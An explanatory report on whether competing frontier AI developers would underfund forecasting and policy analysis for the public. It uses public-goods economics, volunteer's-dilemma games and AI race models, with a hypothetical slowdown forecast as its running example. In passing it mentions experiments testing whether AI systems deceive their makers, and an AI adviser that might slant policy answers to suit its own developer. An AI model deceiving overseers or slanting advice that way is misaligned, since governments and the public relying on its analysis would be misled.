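# Would racing AI developers underinvest in forecasting and strategic analysis for society?

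## What public analysis is and why developers matter to it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. These models, known mainly as chatbots and programming tools, can also estimate how likely a recession or war is, or work through what a proposed law would do. Governments and voters could use such analysis, especially about AI itself, where events move quickly and past experience is a poor guide. But it takes money and computing time, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. Economists usually expect private companies to do too little work like this. It is an open question whether that holds for AI developers, who are racing one another but also have unusual reasons to want to know what comes next.

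### Forecasts, strategic analysis and who gets to read them

Forecasting means stating how likely an event is, precisely enough that someone can check afterwards. "China will probably object" is hardly precise enough, unlike "There is a 20 percent chance that China signs by the end of 2027." Over many such forecasts, anyone can score the forecaster by checking, for example, whether events given a 20 percent chance happened about one time in five. Strategic analysis is the wider job of working out a decision-maker's options, how other parties would respond to each, and which uncertainties matter most to the choice.

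Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle advanced AI, describes possible software for forecasting and strategic analysis in *Design sketches* (2026). A user of the forecasting tool would type a question in ordinary language. The tool would turn it into several precise versions, look up how often similar things have happened before, search for further evidence and report probabilities. The tool for scenario planning, a large part of strategic analysis, would identify the main actors in a situation and simulate their decisions step by step, while a "game master" program determined the consequences of each move. It would repeat the simulation hundreds of times and look for points where a small change swung the outcome.

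It is much easier to tell how far to trust forecasts than scenarios. Forecasts can be compared with what happened, so developers can train a system on its own record, and Forethought judged in February 2026 that AI forecasters were already comparable to strong human ones. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and until then readers have trouble telling insight from a coherent story. Yet a government choosing between policies often needs scenarios more than a numerical forecast.

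In this report, public analysis means forecasts and strategic analysis made to inform the decisions of governments and the public, and available to both. Private foresight means forecasts and analysis that a developer makes for its own decisions and need not share. The same content may be either. A memo on next year's likely AI regulation is private foresight while a developer uses it only for internal planning, and becomes public analysis if the developer releases it for others to use. A confidential briefing to one ministry falls somewhere between the two, since it informs a government but the public cannot read or criticise it.

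### Why an hour of computing has a price beyond the electricity

AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so ten thousand chips provide 240,000 GPU-hours a day. A developer divides those hours among training new models, running finished models for customers (inference), and running experiments to help develop the next generation.

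An hour of chip time spent on one of these jobs, such as simulating how a trade ministry would react to a treaty, can't be spent on another, such as training a model. A developer can order more chips, but they take time to arrive and need buildings and power, so its supply is roughly fixed in any given month. The true cost of a forecast is therefore its opportunity cost, meaning whatever the developer would otherwise have done with those hours.

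The inference budget hardly matters for a single quick forecast. It matters more for the kind of analysis a government would want before signing an agreement, where the system researches each party and then simulates the situation hundreds of times. Forethought expects that such tools may need large inference budgets, so it expects the main users to be governments, companies and other organisations, with ordinary people benefiting indirectly.

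### An example: the slowdown forecast

The example used here starts from a real proposal. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and limits among developers in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The leaders of OpenAI and SpaceXAI also said that development needs to slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The report listed obstacles, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump.

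On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which contains principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to improve future models. In the newsletter article *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) adds that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) criticized the 14-day offer, comparing it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

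Much of this dispute is over predictions. Amodei wrote in September that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. This prediction is consequential, but he attached no probability to it. Häggström's reply also depends on a prediction, about how few generations of models separate today's systems from dangerous ones.

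Suppose a frontier developer has its best model spend several weeks forecasting what would happen if the leading developers and their governments agreed to slow frontier training. This "slowdown forecast" would give the chance that each party signs and the chance that each still complies a year later. It would also estimate how much ground developers outside the agreement would gain, compare a 60-day wait with a 90-day one, and identify which terms matter most to the agreement's success. Human experts at the company would check the reasoning before anyone relied on it.

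Officials in Washington and Beijing, legislators, rival developers and voters could all use such a forecast, but none of them would pay for it. If the forecast showed that an agreement would hold and would lower the risk of a disaster, it would strengthen the case for rules that delay the forecasting company's own next model. Those rules would delay its rivals too, which would reduce the harm to the company, and Amodei is asking for them. But a developer that expects to pull ahead would still have something to lose. If the forecast instead showed the agreement collapsing within months, it would give the developer an argument against its own regulation, and outsiders would have good reason to check it carefully.

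### Where the question comes from

The researcher Carl Shulman set out much of the background in two interviews. In the first, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, he considered why governments might fail to slow down together even when all of them would gain. He argued that if a year or two of extra time would avert a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, taking the time is plainly worth it for everyone. But governments may not notice a real risk. Strong evidence would make each government keener to slow down and give it grounds to expect the same of the others, because all of them would be looking at the same facts. Shulman had in mind mainly experiments that reveal whether AI systems deceive their makers. A good public forecast might have some of the same effect, though a weaker one, since a probability is easier to dismiss than a demonstration.

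The second interview, for 80,000 Hours in 2024, dealt directly with AI advice to governments. Shulman's main example was COVID-19, which he estimated did more than $10 trillion of damage. Given the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale, he thought that spending as much as $100 billion a year on prevention would have been justified, and that trustworthy AI advisers could have told leaders so. Once the outbreak began, the same advisers could have warned local officials against playing it down, or shown a president which delays were holding up a vaccine and how they would hurt him at the polls. Shulman is optimistic about the technology, has the benefit of hindsight, and assumes that leaders would have listened, but his example illustrates how much can depend on ordinary policy advice.

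The incentive argument still rests on a distinction Shulman drew between two kinds of forecasts. Forecasts of economic and political events are obviously valuable to financial traders. Forecasts of what different policies would do have "huge social value", but he doubted that they would attract much financing, unless perhaps a government programme paid for them. He did not think the models would lack the ability. Good reasoning about consequences is part of what makes an AI system useful for almost anything, so developers will pursue it anyway, though long-range forecasting is a partial exception that needs separate work. On this view, any shortage would come more from people spending too little time applying the models to public problems than from limits on what the models can do. Shulman also saw a problem with trust. An official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, and gets an answer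 that suits OpenAI, may reasonably wonder whether the answer is biased.

Lukas Finnveden, who credits Shulman with many of the ideas, described two possible futures in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024). He could easily imagine frontier developers working continuously to make their AIs strong forecasters and strategic analysts, and passing those abilities on to other important institutions. He could just as easily imagine developers using their AIs almost exclusively for other things, such as technical research and development. He did not estimate which was more likely, and said that his ability to imagine both might only reflect his own ignorance.

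The second future is plausible partly because of how "understanding" the world differs from "building" technology. Finnveden, who draws this contrast, gives forecasting, policy development and geopolitical strategy as examples of understanding, and programming and AI research as examples of building. Builders generally get faster and clearer feedback, such as seeing whether a program crashes. They can more often use exact mathematical models and split a problem into separate parts, and politics distorts their judgement less. Finnveden notes that each of these differences has exceptions. Still, a company that directs its AIs toward work with quick, measurable results will tend to direct them toward building, even if nobody there has decided that understanding is unimportant.

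Finnveden also explains that developers in particular matter because they will have the newest models, and the methods behind them, before anyone else, so forecasting projects outside the companies might become uncompetitive. He therefore wanted such efforts to start inside the developers, or at least to win support there early. He hoped AI could help answer, among other questions, what would happen if the United States made a particular deal with China on how to handle transformative AI, which is nearly the same question the slowdown forecast addresses.

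Even if useful products get built sooner or later, a slow start can do harm. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) doubts that anyone could move an important application forward by decades, and suggests that outside effort might speed up the most obviously profitable ones by only weeks or months. But it also says that "the market has gaps, and needs time to work", and suggests that applications with weaker commercial incentives could be sped up by many months or even years. When AI is improving quickly, its capabilities can change considerably in a few months. The order of events can also matter, since a reliable forecast of what a slowdown would do is much more useful before governments decide on one than afterwards.

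Forethought connects this to computing time. As AI systems take over more of the research, the people who allocate the chips increasingly decide which applications advance. Extra computing may also improve the results of a finished tool. The essay gives a reason to look for a shortfall, but it doesn't measure how large the market's gaps are in forecasting or any other area.

### What it would mean to underinvest

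Underinvestment means spending less than the amount at which one more dollar would bring society a dollar of benefit. To take invented figures, suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on public analysis, and another $1 million would improve public decisions enough to bring society $4 million of benefit. The developer is underinvesting, even if it already spends more than all its rivals combined. If instead it spends nothing, but good forecasts are freely available elsewhere and $1 million of its own spending would add only $200,000 of value, then nothing is the right amount. The comparison also has to count what society loses when chips are used for analysis instead of something else, such as medical research, so more spending is not always better.

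A list of published reports, however long or short, therefore cannot establish whether a developer does enough public analysis. Judging that also requires some idea of how valuable the next report would be.

Whether developers make the analysis, whether they publish it, and whether anyone else could make it are separate questions. A developer might never run the slowdown forecast. Or it might run the forecast carefully, use it to plan its own training schedule, and keep the result in-house, in which case a larger budget would do nothing for the public. If others are doing the work, the public may lose little when a developer does none. On September 14, 2026, the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity*, in which its experts assessed the developers' new commitments. An organization can therefore produce public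 analysis of a slowdown without owning a frontier model. It is much less clear whether outsiders can match what a developer could do with its newest model and a large stock of chips.

The incentive argument is that racing developers will produce and share less public analysis than would be best for society. Public analysis mostly benefits people who do not pay the developer for it, including its rivals and regulators, so it has the main features of what economists call a public good. Every GPU-hour devoted to it is also one the developer cannot use to advance its own models, and in a race that delay is a serious disadvantage.

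There are four main replies. The first is that developers will pay for public analysis anyway, because they care about their reputation or consider the analysis part of their mission. The second is that regulators and governments will demand it or buy it. The third is that developers will produce it because they need such foresight for their own decisions. The fourth is that universities, think tanks and forecasting companies can supply whatever the developers do not.

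## Why public analysis has wide benefits and little revenue

Many governments and a million voters can read the same forecast at almost no extra cost, because reading it doesn't use it up. In "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954), the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of such a good a society should produce. Because everybody uses the same unit at once, the cost of producing a little more has to be compared with the sum of what all the users would pay for it, whereas the cost of another loaf of bread only has to be compared with what one buyer would pay.

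Suppose another week of simulations for the slowdown forecast would cost $3 million and be worth $1 million to each of five governments. Together they would gain $5 million, so the simulations are worth running. But no government would pay the $3 million alone, because its own benefit would be only $1 million.

The governments could share the cost, but each has a reason not to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the problem with Bob and Sally, who want a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of them. If they split the cost equally, each gains 25. If Sally pays alone, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally, so neither pays and they get no station. Asking them what the station is worth hardly helps, because anyone who expects to be charged based on their answer will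 understate it. Samuelson concluded that no decentralised market or voting system could find the right amount of a public good.

Under the second condition of the usual definition, which Richard Musgrave introduced in 1959, a public good must be hard to withhold from people who don't pay. A developer can choose whether its forecast meets this condition. It can keep the forecast behind a password and charge for access, as a cinema sells tickets to a film that many people can watch together. Once it publishes the forecast, anyone can read and criticise it, and the developer can no longer charge for it.

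Few real goods fit the definition exactly. In *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's theory, Hammond recounts the economist Stephen Enke's 1955 objection that highways, libraries and hospitals all get worse when other people use them. Samuelson agreed that he had described an extreme, and replied that most of what governments do is a blend. Forecasts are a blend too. A forecast that oil will become more expensive is worth a lot to the first trader who acts on it, but almost nothing to the thousandth, because the price has already moved. A forecast of whether a treaty would hold stays just as useful when a second government reads it, and may become more useful, since governments working from the same forecast have less to disagree about.

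### Why a forecast is hard to sell

A developer that cannot charge for a published forecast might try selling the forecast privately instead. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why information of any kind is difficult to sell this way.

Suppose a developer offers the slowdown forecast to a trade ministry for $2 million. The forecast is worth little if it only confirms what officials already believe, but more than $2 million if it changes their whole negotiating position. The officials can't tell which without reading it, and once they have read it, they no longer need to pay for it.

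Arrow noted that a buyer may fall back on the past value of similar information. This works fairly well for a monthly inflation forecast, where the seller has a long record and each issue resembles the last, but badly for advice about a treaty without precedent. A ministry that pays the average price for advice about treaties will overpay for most of it and refuse the rare study that is worth far more.

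A buyer can also copy the information for almost nothing and pass it on, or sell it in competition with the original seller. Contracts and property rights help, but Arrow thought they could never fully solve this problem, because using information tends to reveal it. For example, if a delegation suddenly insists on a 90-day wait between training a model and using it in research, the other delegations can guess what its forecast showed. Employees also change jobs and take what they know with them.

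Even when a developer can sell its analysis, society loses some of the benefit. Any price high enough to pay for the analysis keeps out some people who would have used it, although serving them would cost almost nothing. Charging for access can therefore raise the developer's capture share, the fraction of the total benefit that reaches it, but it makes the total smaller.

Arrow concluded that private companies would spend too little on research, partly for these reasons and partly because research is risky. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results serve mainly as material for further research. In his example, someone discovers that a metal resists heat. A manufacturer who uses the metal could perhaps be made to pay for the discovery. In principle, an inventor who hears of it and tests related metals should pay too, but nobody could write a patent law precise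 enough to require that. Much public analysis is also material for further work, which makes it hard to charge everyone who benefits. For example, an economist might use the developer's estimate of how many parties would comply with a treaty to study chip exports, and a legislator might then rely on the economist's study.

Richard Nelson had made a related argument in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). Discoveries are often useful in industries far from that of the company that paid for them, and Nelson preferred universities and public laboratories for basic research because they were used to publishing what they found. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he still agreed with most of this but admitted some mistakes. He had assumed that nobody could patent basic science, but courts had since allowed patents on purified proteins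 and isolated genes. He had also thought basic researchers were indifferent to practical uses, until he studied the invention of the transistor at Bell Laboratories, a corporate laboratory.

Companies pay for some basic research, especially when it bears on their own problems. They carried out roughly a fifth of it in the United States in the mid-1990s. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) considered several theoretical objections to public funding but found that the evidence supported the usual presumption that too little money goes into new knowledge without government help. Forecasters are in a weaker commercial position than the geneticists in Nelson's example because they cannot patent a probability estimate.

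### How large the shortfall could be

A simple model shows how quickly a low capture share can reduce spending. Suppose that spending s dollars on public analysis gives society a benefit worth b√s dollars, where b measures how valuable the analysis is. The square root means that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. Society does best when one more dollar of spending brings exactly one more dollar of benefit, which happens when b/(2√s) = 1, so the best amount is s* = (b/2)².

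A developer that captures share a of the benefit receives ab√s but pays the full cost s. It increases spending until its marginal benefit, ab/(2√s), equals 1, which happens at s = (ab/2)² = a²s*. A developer that captures 10 percent of the benefit therefore spends 1 percent of the best amount, s*.

With b = 20 and everything in millions of dollars, the best amount to spend is 100, which produces a benefit of 200 and a net gain of 100. The developer that captures 10 percent of the benefit spends 1, which produces a benefit of 20, of which it keeps 2. Society's net gain is then 19, which is 81 percent below the best outcome even though spending is 99 percent too low, because the first dollars do the most good.

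These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the benefit grows with the square root of spending. More generally, let the benefit be b × s^k, where k lies between 0 and 1. The benefits of analysis level off quickly when k is low and grow almost in proportion to spending when k is close to 1. The developer then chooses a^(1/(1 − k)) times the best amount.

| Value of k | Extra benefit from doubling the spending | Spending at a 10% capture share, relative to the best amount | Spending at a 50% capture share, relative to the best amount |
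|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 5.6% | 42% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 41% | 1% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 0.001% | 3% |

The curve also doesn't have to be smooth. If a forecast needs $5 million to be useful and gains nothing from more, a developer will spend either $5 million or nothing. If the developer captures 10 percent of the forecast's value to society, it will fund the forecast when that value exceeds $50 million, and there will be no shortfall.

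Private research spending suggests that the square-root model shouldn't be taken literally. *R and D is a huge externality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from an estimate that companies keep only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, and discusses why they still do so much research. At that share, the model predicts that companies spend 0.04 percent of the best amount. American companies alone spend more than $500 billion a year, but even $500 billion would imply a best amount of $1,250 trillion, roughly ten times world output. So the model must be wrong for research in general. Perhaps returns fall off faster than a square root, or companies keep a larger share of the next dollar's benefit than of the average dollar's. Either way, a low capture share is good evidence of some shortfall but doesn't reliably show how large it is.

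The capture share for public analysis is unknown. It would include any gain from a better reputation or wiser regulation, as well as money from customers. It could be negative for a particular study if the findings led to rules that cost the developer more than it gained. The model uses the ordinary cost of computing time, but a developer in a race may value those hours more highly and so spend even less on analysis.

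### When one good analysis is enough

So far the calculation has treated each developer separately, but the analysis available from all sources together is what matters to officials. An official with five shallow forecasts of a treaty would mostly want the best one, because combining them would not produce one deep forecast.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) classified public goods by how individual contributions combine. If each landowner on an island builds one stretch of a sea wall, the lowest stretch determines how safe everyone is, so the wall is a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions tend to fall short by more for best-shot goods than for ordinary public goods, and by less for weakest-link goods. A landowner who neglects the wall gets flooded too, while someone who skips a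 best-shot contribution loses nothing if another person makes it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer) found the same ranking in experiments where participants chose one after another.

But the public can have the slowdown forecast if just one developer pays for it, even if most never would.

Analysis is only partly a best-shot good. The average of several independent forecasts is usually more accurate than most of them, and a rival's study lets readers check the first developer's work. In *Weak Links, Good Shots*, Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's cases as the ends of a range that also includes "better-shot" goods, where larger contributions count for more but smaller ones still help. Public analysis is probably a better-shot good, because a second study is useful but much less valuable than the first.

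When one contribution is enough, everybody may wait for somebody else to make it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this as a game. Each of N parties decides whether to give up an amount K. If at least one does, all of them receive a benefit U, which is larger than K. If nobody does, they all get nothing.

Suppose the parties are identical and have no way to agree on who should act. In the symmetric equilibrium, each party waits with the same probability q, at which acting and waiting are equally attractive. Acting brings U − K for certain. Waiting brings U unless the other N − 1 parties all wait too, which has probability q^(N−1). The two are equal when q^(N−1) = K/U. The probability that all N parties wait and no one supplies the good is therefore q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

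If the cost of supplying the good is half of each party's benefit, no one supplies it 25 percent of the time with two parties, about 35 percent with three and 44 percent with six. Failure becomes more likely as the group grows because each party relies more on the others, waiting 87 percent of the time in a group of six compared with half the time in a group of two. This fits an older conclusion of the economist Mancur Olson, quoted in *Let George Do It*, that larger groups fall further short of supplying the best amount of a collective good.

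Real people volunteer somewhat more often than the theory predicts. In Diekmann's *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993), students at the University of Mannheim played a written version of the game for small sums of money. The analysis covers the 301 who understood the payoffs. When volunteering cost 50 and the good was worth 100, 39 percent waited for someone else to volunteer when they had one partner, and 72 percent did when they had four. The theory predicts 50 and 84 percent. At the students' rates, a pair would go without the good about 15 percent of the time and a group of five about 19 percent.

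Diekmann was mainly interested in what happens when one player has more reason to act. In the mixed equilibrium, each player waits just often enough to leave the other indifferent between waiting and volunteering. So if one player's cost falls from 50 to 10, the theory makes the strange prediction that the *other* player will volunteer more often. The students did nearly the opposite. Those with a cost of 10 waited only 5 percent of the time, and those with a cost of 50 who faced such a partner waited 81 percent of the time. Both sides apparently found it obvious who should act. At those rates, a pair would go without the good only about 4 percent of the time.

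In the theory, only the ratio of cost to benefit matters, so a party with five times the stake is in the same position as one with a fifth of the cost. Anthropic, whose head has publicly argued for a slowdown, might have a larger stake in the slowdown forecast than a rival that expects to win the race, and both companies might expect Anthropic to produce it. But a small advantage made little difference in larger groups. When one player in a group of five had a cost of 40 and the others had a cost of 50, 70 percent of the favoured players waited, about the same as in groups where everyone was equal. A developer that cares only slightly more than its rivals may therefore not see the forecast as its job, and if it cares much more, readers may suspect that it wanted a particular answer.

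Developers can also talk to one another, unlike the students. In Diekmann's original paper, only the version of the game with free communication had a definitive answer to what a rational player should do. Developers might also share the work. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls as more parties join in, so a larger group can be more likely to supply the good.

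In all of these games, each party would rather pay alone than go without. But if the forecast costs $5 million and no developer would gain more than $1 million from it, none will volunteer to produce it. Whether a developer produces it then depends on whether anyone will pay the developer to do so.

### Which forecasts have paying customers

Some forecasts do earn money. Investment funds subscribe to economic forecasts, and companies hire consultants to assess political risks. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a good forecaster can profit by buying underpriced contracts.

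Subscriptions, consulting and prediction markets each get around Arrow's paradox. Subscribers judge the next issue by earlier ones. A consultant's client agrees to pay before seeing the answer, and buys the consultant's best judgement rather than a specific result, which Arrow observed is true of professional services in general. The client can also choose a question that matters to hardly anyone else, so leaks do little harm. A trader on a prediction market can profit from a forecast without selling it, by trading before the price changes.

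Prediction markets also benefit the public, since anyone can read the price without paying the traders whose research moved it. But a negotiator cannot learn from the price why a treaty would fail or which clause to change, and the traders who know have little reason to explain.

People pay for a forecast when they can gain a lot by acting on it themselves, preferably before others do. They are also more willing to pay if the outcome will be known soon, because they can then judge how good the forecaster is. Parts of the slowdown forecast would meet these conditions. Investors in chip companies would pay to know whether China will sign by the end of 2027, because a signature would move share prices. A company planning a data centre would pay for an estimate of how much training the agreement would delay. Companies may even spend too much on forecasts that mainly help them get ahead of one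 another.

An answer to whether a 90-day wait would prevent more harm than a 60-day wait is much harder to sell, because the benefit of getting it right would be spread across billions of people. If legislators chose 60 days, nobody would see what 90 would have done, so the forecaster could not build a track record either. A prediction market can offer contracts that are refunded unless a given policy passes, but traders have little reason to study a contract that will probably be refunded. The prices can also mislead. If governments impose long waits only when they are already alarmed, the market may show a high risk of disaster under long waits, even if the waits reduce the risk.

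Shulman drew this distinction between forecasts of events, which traders want, and forecasts of what policies would do. Policy forecasts do have some buyers, such as trade associations that want to influence a law. But these buyers will pay most for analysis that helps their case, and they don't have to publish analysis that doesn't.

The paid market still helps public analysis indirectly. A developer that builds a good forecasting system for investors can also use it for policy questions without paying to develop it again. It would only have to pay for computing time and for experts to check the results. That cost could be modest for a short forecast, but not for hundreds of long simulations.

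Arrow expected that governments and other bodies that do not seek profit would have to finance much of the research that markets neglect. Some analysis of AI already reaches the public this way. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a free annual review initiated by governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and over 100 experts contributed to it. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective measures, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2026 edition added forecasts and scenarios, using research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Most of the writers worked at universities and research institutes, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed it.

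### What a model of safety spending adds

Collecting the full benefit can be hard even when the beneficiaries are paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the provider, bear the cost of such accidents.

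The provider first chooses how much to spend on making its model safer. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model, decides how much to spend on its own further safety training, and chooses how much to sell. More safety training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge more for it and has a reason to spend on safety even though accidents cost it nothing directly. But the agencies keep part of the gain. If the fee is a flat subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider gets about half of what the deal adds to their joint profits, although it has already paid for all of its safety work. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The agencies generally invest more than would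 maximise the industry's profit, because an agency that cuts its costs takes some sales from competitors, so its own gain can be larger than the industry's.

Like Tsoy's provider, a developer that publishes analysis pays for the work first and collects only part of the benefit. But the provider can refuse access to an agency that does not pay. Anyone can read published analysis, so the developer has nobody to bargain with and its share is likely to be well below half. Safety work also makes the provider's product more attractive, whereas a published forecast may help pass a law that reduces the developer's revenue.

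The comparison is limited because Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. It does not estimate how much developers underspend on studying a catastrophe. They might have far more to lose in one than a provider does when its customers deal with the accidents.

### Developers would suffer from a disaster too

One can object that AI developers already have strong selfish reasons to find out what is coming. People often compare AI companies with factories that pollute a river, but nobody who works at an AI company can live out of reach of a global catastrophe the way a factory owner can live upstream. Even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company. If developers act dangerously, it may be because they cannot foresee the effects of AI, not because they expect others to suffer the harm.

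This is a good objection to the claim that developers have no reason to pay for analysis, but a weaker one to the claim that they will pay too little. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, about Shulman's figure for COVID-19, and that this includes the entire value of a developer worth $1 trillion. A $20 million study that lowered the chance of the disaster by one in 10,000 would be worth $1 billion to the world and $100 million to the developer, so the developer would pay for it out of self-interest alone. Suppose a second $20 million study would lower the chance by a further one in 200,000. It would be worth $50 million to the world but only $5 million to the developer, so the developer would not pay for it.

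In the square-root model, likewise, a developer's spending depends on its own stake, ab, and how far it falls short depends on its share of the total, a, so a developer with an enormous stake can spend heavily and still underinvest. Its stake matters more if the analysis is a best-shot good, because a single study that is worth the cost to one developer may be most of what the public needs. The objection is therefore strongest for a few important studies of catastrophic risk. It is weak for ordinary questions, such as how a tax on data centres would affect electricity bills, where a wrong answer would harm the public much more than the developer.

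If ignorance is the main danger, good forecasts are also more valuable, but their benefits still go mostly to people who did not pay for them, including some who could cause a disaster. A developer worried about a rival's recklessness may gain little from a warning that only its own staff can read, so it has a selfish reason to share the warning with the rival.

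## How a race raises the cost of spending compute on public analysis

Even a developer with no competitors would collect only a small part of the benefit of its public analysis. Competition adds the risk that a developer will fall behind if it uses its chips to simulate treaty negotiations while a rival trains its next model. Falling behind could cost the developer far more than the chips do.

The race premium, r, is this extra cost divided by the market price of the compute. When r is 0, an hour of chip time costs the developer only its market price. When r is 1, the developer treats an hour as costing twice that much, because using it for research instead would help the company stay ahead.

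### Adding a race to the model

In the square-root model, spending s dollars on public analysis now costs the developer the equivalent of (1 + r)s dollars. The developer increases spending until its marginal benefit, ab/(2√s), equals 1 + r, so it spends s = (a/(1 + r))²s*. With a 10 percent capture share and a premium of 1, it supplies 0.25 percent of the best amount, s*, compared with 1 percent if it had no rivals.

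| Race premium | Spending at a 10% capture share, relative to the best amount | Spending at a 50% capture share, relative to the best amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.44% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 1.6% |

A premium of 1 has the same effect as halving the capture share. How much harm it does depends on how much the developer would have spent without it. In the earlier example, the best amount of spending brought society a net gain of $100 million. A 10 percent capture share alone reduces that gain by $81 million, and a premium of 1 reduces it by about another $9 million. A 50 percent capture share alone reduces it by only $25 million, and the premium reduces it by another $31 million. The race therefore does the most harm to analysis that developers would otherwise have had good reasons to pay for.

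The premium applies only to resources that the race makes scarce. If half the cost of a forecast is computing time and the other half is pay for experts who would not otherwise be improving models, a premium of 1 doubles the cost of the computing time and raises the total cost by half.

The best amount of public analysis also depends on how much society values speed. Suppose slower AI research delays medical treatments, making an hour of chip time worth twice its market price to society as well. The best amount then falls to a quarter of s*, and a developer with a premium of 1 again supplies 1 percent of it, so the race adds nothing to the shortfall. But if Amodei is right that development should slow down, moving an hour of chip time from training to analysis helps both by slowing development and by producing analysis, so the best amount is higher than s*. People who disagree about how fast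 AI should advance will therefore disagree about how much the race distorts spending on analysis.

A developer that could always rent more chips at the market price would keep renting them for research until one more hour was worth no more than the rent. The race would lead it to own or rent more chips, but the premium on the last hour would be zero, so it could run a forecast on extra chips without slowing its research.

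Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply of AI chips, and that all the best-funded frontier developers together probably used less than half. A developer may not be able to get the rest quickly. Other companies have contracts for many of those chips, and a developer may be unwilling to run its most valuable unreleased model on machines it does not control. Epoch AI also thought that the leading developers might take a much larger share of the supply within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how fast the world can make chips. The premium is likely to be highest in those conditions, when chips are scarce and rivals are close.

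### Models of the race

Much of the formal work on AI races follows *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids a disaster with probability equal to its safety level.

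Suppose every team knows the others' skill and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 in skill, it can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without risking defeat, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing anything below 0.2, and would do so because it prefers a small chance of a safe victory to certain defeat.

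In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about who is ahead can also increase it, because a team that knows its lead is small will take fewer safety precautions. A public forecast that revealed how close two developers were might therefore make both hurry, even if governments found it useful.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed, according to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A single firm would have no rivals to beat, but when there are several firms, each can gain by taking business from the others, even if the industry as a whole gains nothing.

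Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how much this speeds up the industry. In Gan's model, each developer devotes 5 percent of its computing to safety and chooses how to divide the rest between customers and capability research. The race covers a "takeoff", which begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching the end earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them would have earned.

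The developers can reduce the danger by slowing down, which gives them more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability. Gan uses the model to work out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of a catastrophe when both are small.

If three developers decide together, a month's delay has to cut the hazard by only 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A developer that slows down alone cuts the hazard by only a third as much as all three would, so the required cut from a month's delay by all three triples to 0.75 points. That developer also loses some of its chance at the prize, which adds 7.5 points and raises the requirement to about 8.3 points.

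In symbols, the requirement is Nd + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of developers, d is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain at the end of the takeoff. κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a developer's odds. Gan uses N = 3, d = 0.25 percent, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075.

With these values, racing developers put half of their computing into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If all three followed the rule that is best for them as a group, they would put only 0.06 percent into capability research and take 69 months, and the probability would fall to 6 percent. If only one developer follows the rule, the others cut their research share from 50 percent to 35, and the probability is still 57 percent.

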